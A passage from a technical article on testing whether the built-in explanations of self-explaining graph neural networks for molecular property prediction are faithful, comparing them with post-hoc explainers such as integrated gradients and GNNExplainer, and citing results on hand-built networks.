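One difficulty with step 4 is that some methods score atoms and others score bonds. Rao and colleagues convert bond scores to atom scores by giving half of each bond's score to each of its two atoms. If all three bonds in nitromethane score 0.5, the nitrogen gets 0.75 and the other atoms get 0.25 each, so the nitrogen scores highest even though the bonds scored equally.

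The choice of test in step 5 can also favour one type of explanation. GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the molecule that preserves the prediction, so it has an advantage on any test of sufficiency.

### Explaining the classifier or the whole network

For a two-part network, step 3 leaves open what the post-hoc explainer should explain. An evaluator can hold the relevance scores fixed and explain only the classifier, or let the scores change with the input and explain the whole network. With soft scores $m$, the slope of the output has two parts:

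$$\frac{df}{dx} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}}_{\text{scores held fixed}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial g}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}}_{\text{through the extractor}}$$

Explaining the classifier alone drops the second part, which is where a code would show up. Suppose an extractor detects a nitro group and highlights an unrelated carbon as a signal for "toxic". Let $a$ be the nitro group's feature and $b$ the carbon's. The extractor gives the carbon a score of $a$, and the classifier multiplies that score by $b$, so the output is $a \times b$. With both features at 1, the explanations are:

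| Explanation | Nitro group | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, classifier alone | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, whole network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, whole network, hard selection | 0 | 0.5 |

The classifier-only explanation agrees perfectly with the built-in one, and both omit the nitro group. This agreement is very weak evidence that the built-in explanation is faithful, because the evaluator took the extractor's choice of atoms as given. Only an explanation of the whole network shows that the nitro group determined that choice. Developers claim that the prediction depends on the highlighted atoms, so the whole network is the right target for testing that claim.

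This target can also make a good network look bad. An extractor may need to check a nitrogen's surroundings to confirm that it belongs to a nitro group. Integrated gradients may then give those surroundings some credit, even though a chemist would accept the nitro group alone as the explanation.

The last row of the table shows hard selection, where the extractor rounds the carbon's score to 1 if $a$ is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The rounded score has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so the nitro group gets 0. The carbon gets 0.5 because its score is 1 for only half of the path. The total is therefore 0.5, although the output changed by 1. The missing 0.5 is the jump that the nitro group caused. Evaluators can check for such a shortfall with almost no extra work.

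GNNExplainer has the same problem when it masks the extractor's input, because it relies on slopes to adjust its mask. Developers already work around this during training. GSAT, for example, uses Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the random choice to keep or drop a bond with a smooth approximation. An explainer could do the same, but it would then explain a smoothed version of the network. Changing atoms outright and rerunning the whole network captures the jump, but may produce unfamiliar molecules.

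### The theoretical case for two-part networks

There is a mathematical reason to expect built-in explanations to be more faithful. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if changing the rest of the molecule never affects the output and changing the explanation always does. Their Proposition 4 covers ordinary networks that are injective, meaning that different molecules always produce different outputs. For these networks, the only strictly faithful explanation of a prediction is the entire molecule.

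To prove this, suppose an explanation leaves out one carbon. Altering that carbon gives a different molecule. The output then changes, perhaps only from 0.9000 to 0.8999, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. If the explanation includes the whole molecule, nothing outside it can change, and any change inside it affects the output.

This explanation is useless because it would be the same whatever the network had learned. The proposition assumes two possible labels and allows evaluators to alter or remove parts of the molecule but not add any. If they can add parts, there may be no strictly faithful explanation.

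A two-part network can avoid this result because its extractor can discard information. If the extractor returns the same nitro group for nitromethane, nitroethane and 1-nitropropane, the classifier gives all three the same output. The whole network is then not injective, so a small explanation can be strictly faithful if the extractor is stable and the classifier uses only what the extractor returns.

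That is an advantage in principle, but it supports existing designs less than it might appear to. With soft scores, the classifier still receives the whole molecule in weighted form, so a GSAT network can be injective too. The definition also counts a change of 0.0001, which is too small to matter to a chemist. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that one can accept a smaller explanation that is faithful enough, and a post-hoc explainer might find one.

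Ordinary networks don't have to be injective either. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 such networks by hand, so that each detects one chemical pattern and uses only the atoms in it. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. A small explanation can be sufficient for these networks, even though they have no extractor.

The usual training target, the smallest subgraph with the right label, further weakens the case for built-in explanations. In the paper that introduced SMGNN, Azzolin and colleagues prove that on some tasks this subgraph has a degree of faithfulness of zero, like an explanation that highlights only one of two nitro groups. They also prove that an explanation is perfectly sufficient exactly when it contains a minimal sufficient reason, whether an extractor or a post-hoc explainer produced it.

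### When the two explanations disagree

Even comparing the two explanations on the same network wouldn't show directly which one is wrong. The built-in explanation may be a code, or the post-hoc explainer may have failed. Both may also be right, for example if a molecule has two nitro groups and each explanation highlights a different one. Post-hoc explainers also often disagree with each other. Proszewska and colleagues found that even similar methods can give very different explanations of the same molecule.

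Post-hoc explainers can fail badly even on the hand-built networks, where the network itself is not at fault. Matuszek and colleagues counted an explainer as perfect on a pattern only if it ranked the pattern's atoms above all others in every test molecule that contained the pattern. They also built two versions of each network, which give the same yes-or-no answers but combine evidence across atoms differently. One takes the maximum, and the other uses a smoother calculation.

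| Explainer | Perfect patterns, maximum | Perfect patterns, smoother version |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| GNNExplainer | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| PGExplainer | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were no better than random on most patterns. Integrated gradients did much better, but its success depended on a detail of the calculation that doesn't affect which atoms matter. Matuszek and colleagues also built a network that reliably detects its pattern but makes integrated gradients spread its scores over the whole molecule. They caution that these failures may be rarer or absent in other networks.

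The same approach could work for self-explaining networks. A researcher could set the weights of an extractor and a classifier by hand, including one pair that uses a code, and then score the built-in and post-hoc explanations against the known computation.

When the built-in and post-hoc explanations of a trained network disagree, the best way to settle the disagreement is to test the disputed atoms. Suppose integrated gradients highlights a nitro group that the built-in explanation omits. A chemist can replace the nitro group with several other groups that give realistic molecules, keep the atoms in the built-in explanation unchanged, and rerun the whole network. If the prediction changes, the built-in explanation was not sufficient, even if integrated gradients is often unreliable. If the prediction stays the same, integrated gradients may have been wrong, or the molecule may contain other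 evidence that is enough to support the prediction without the nitro group.
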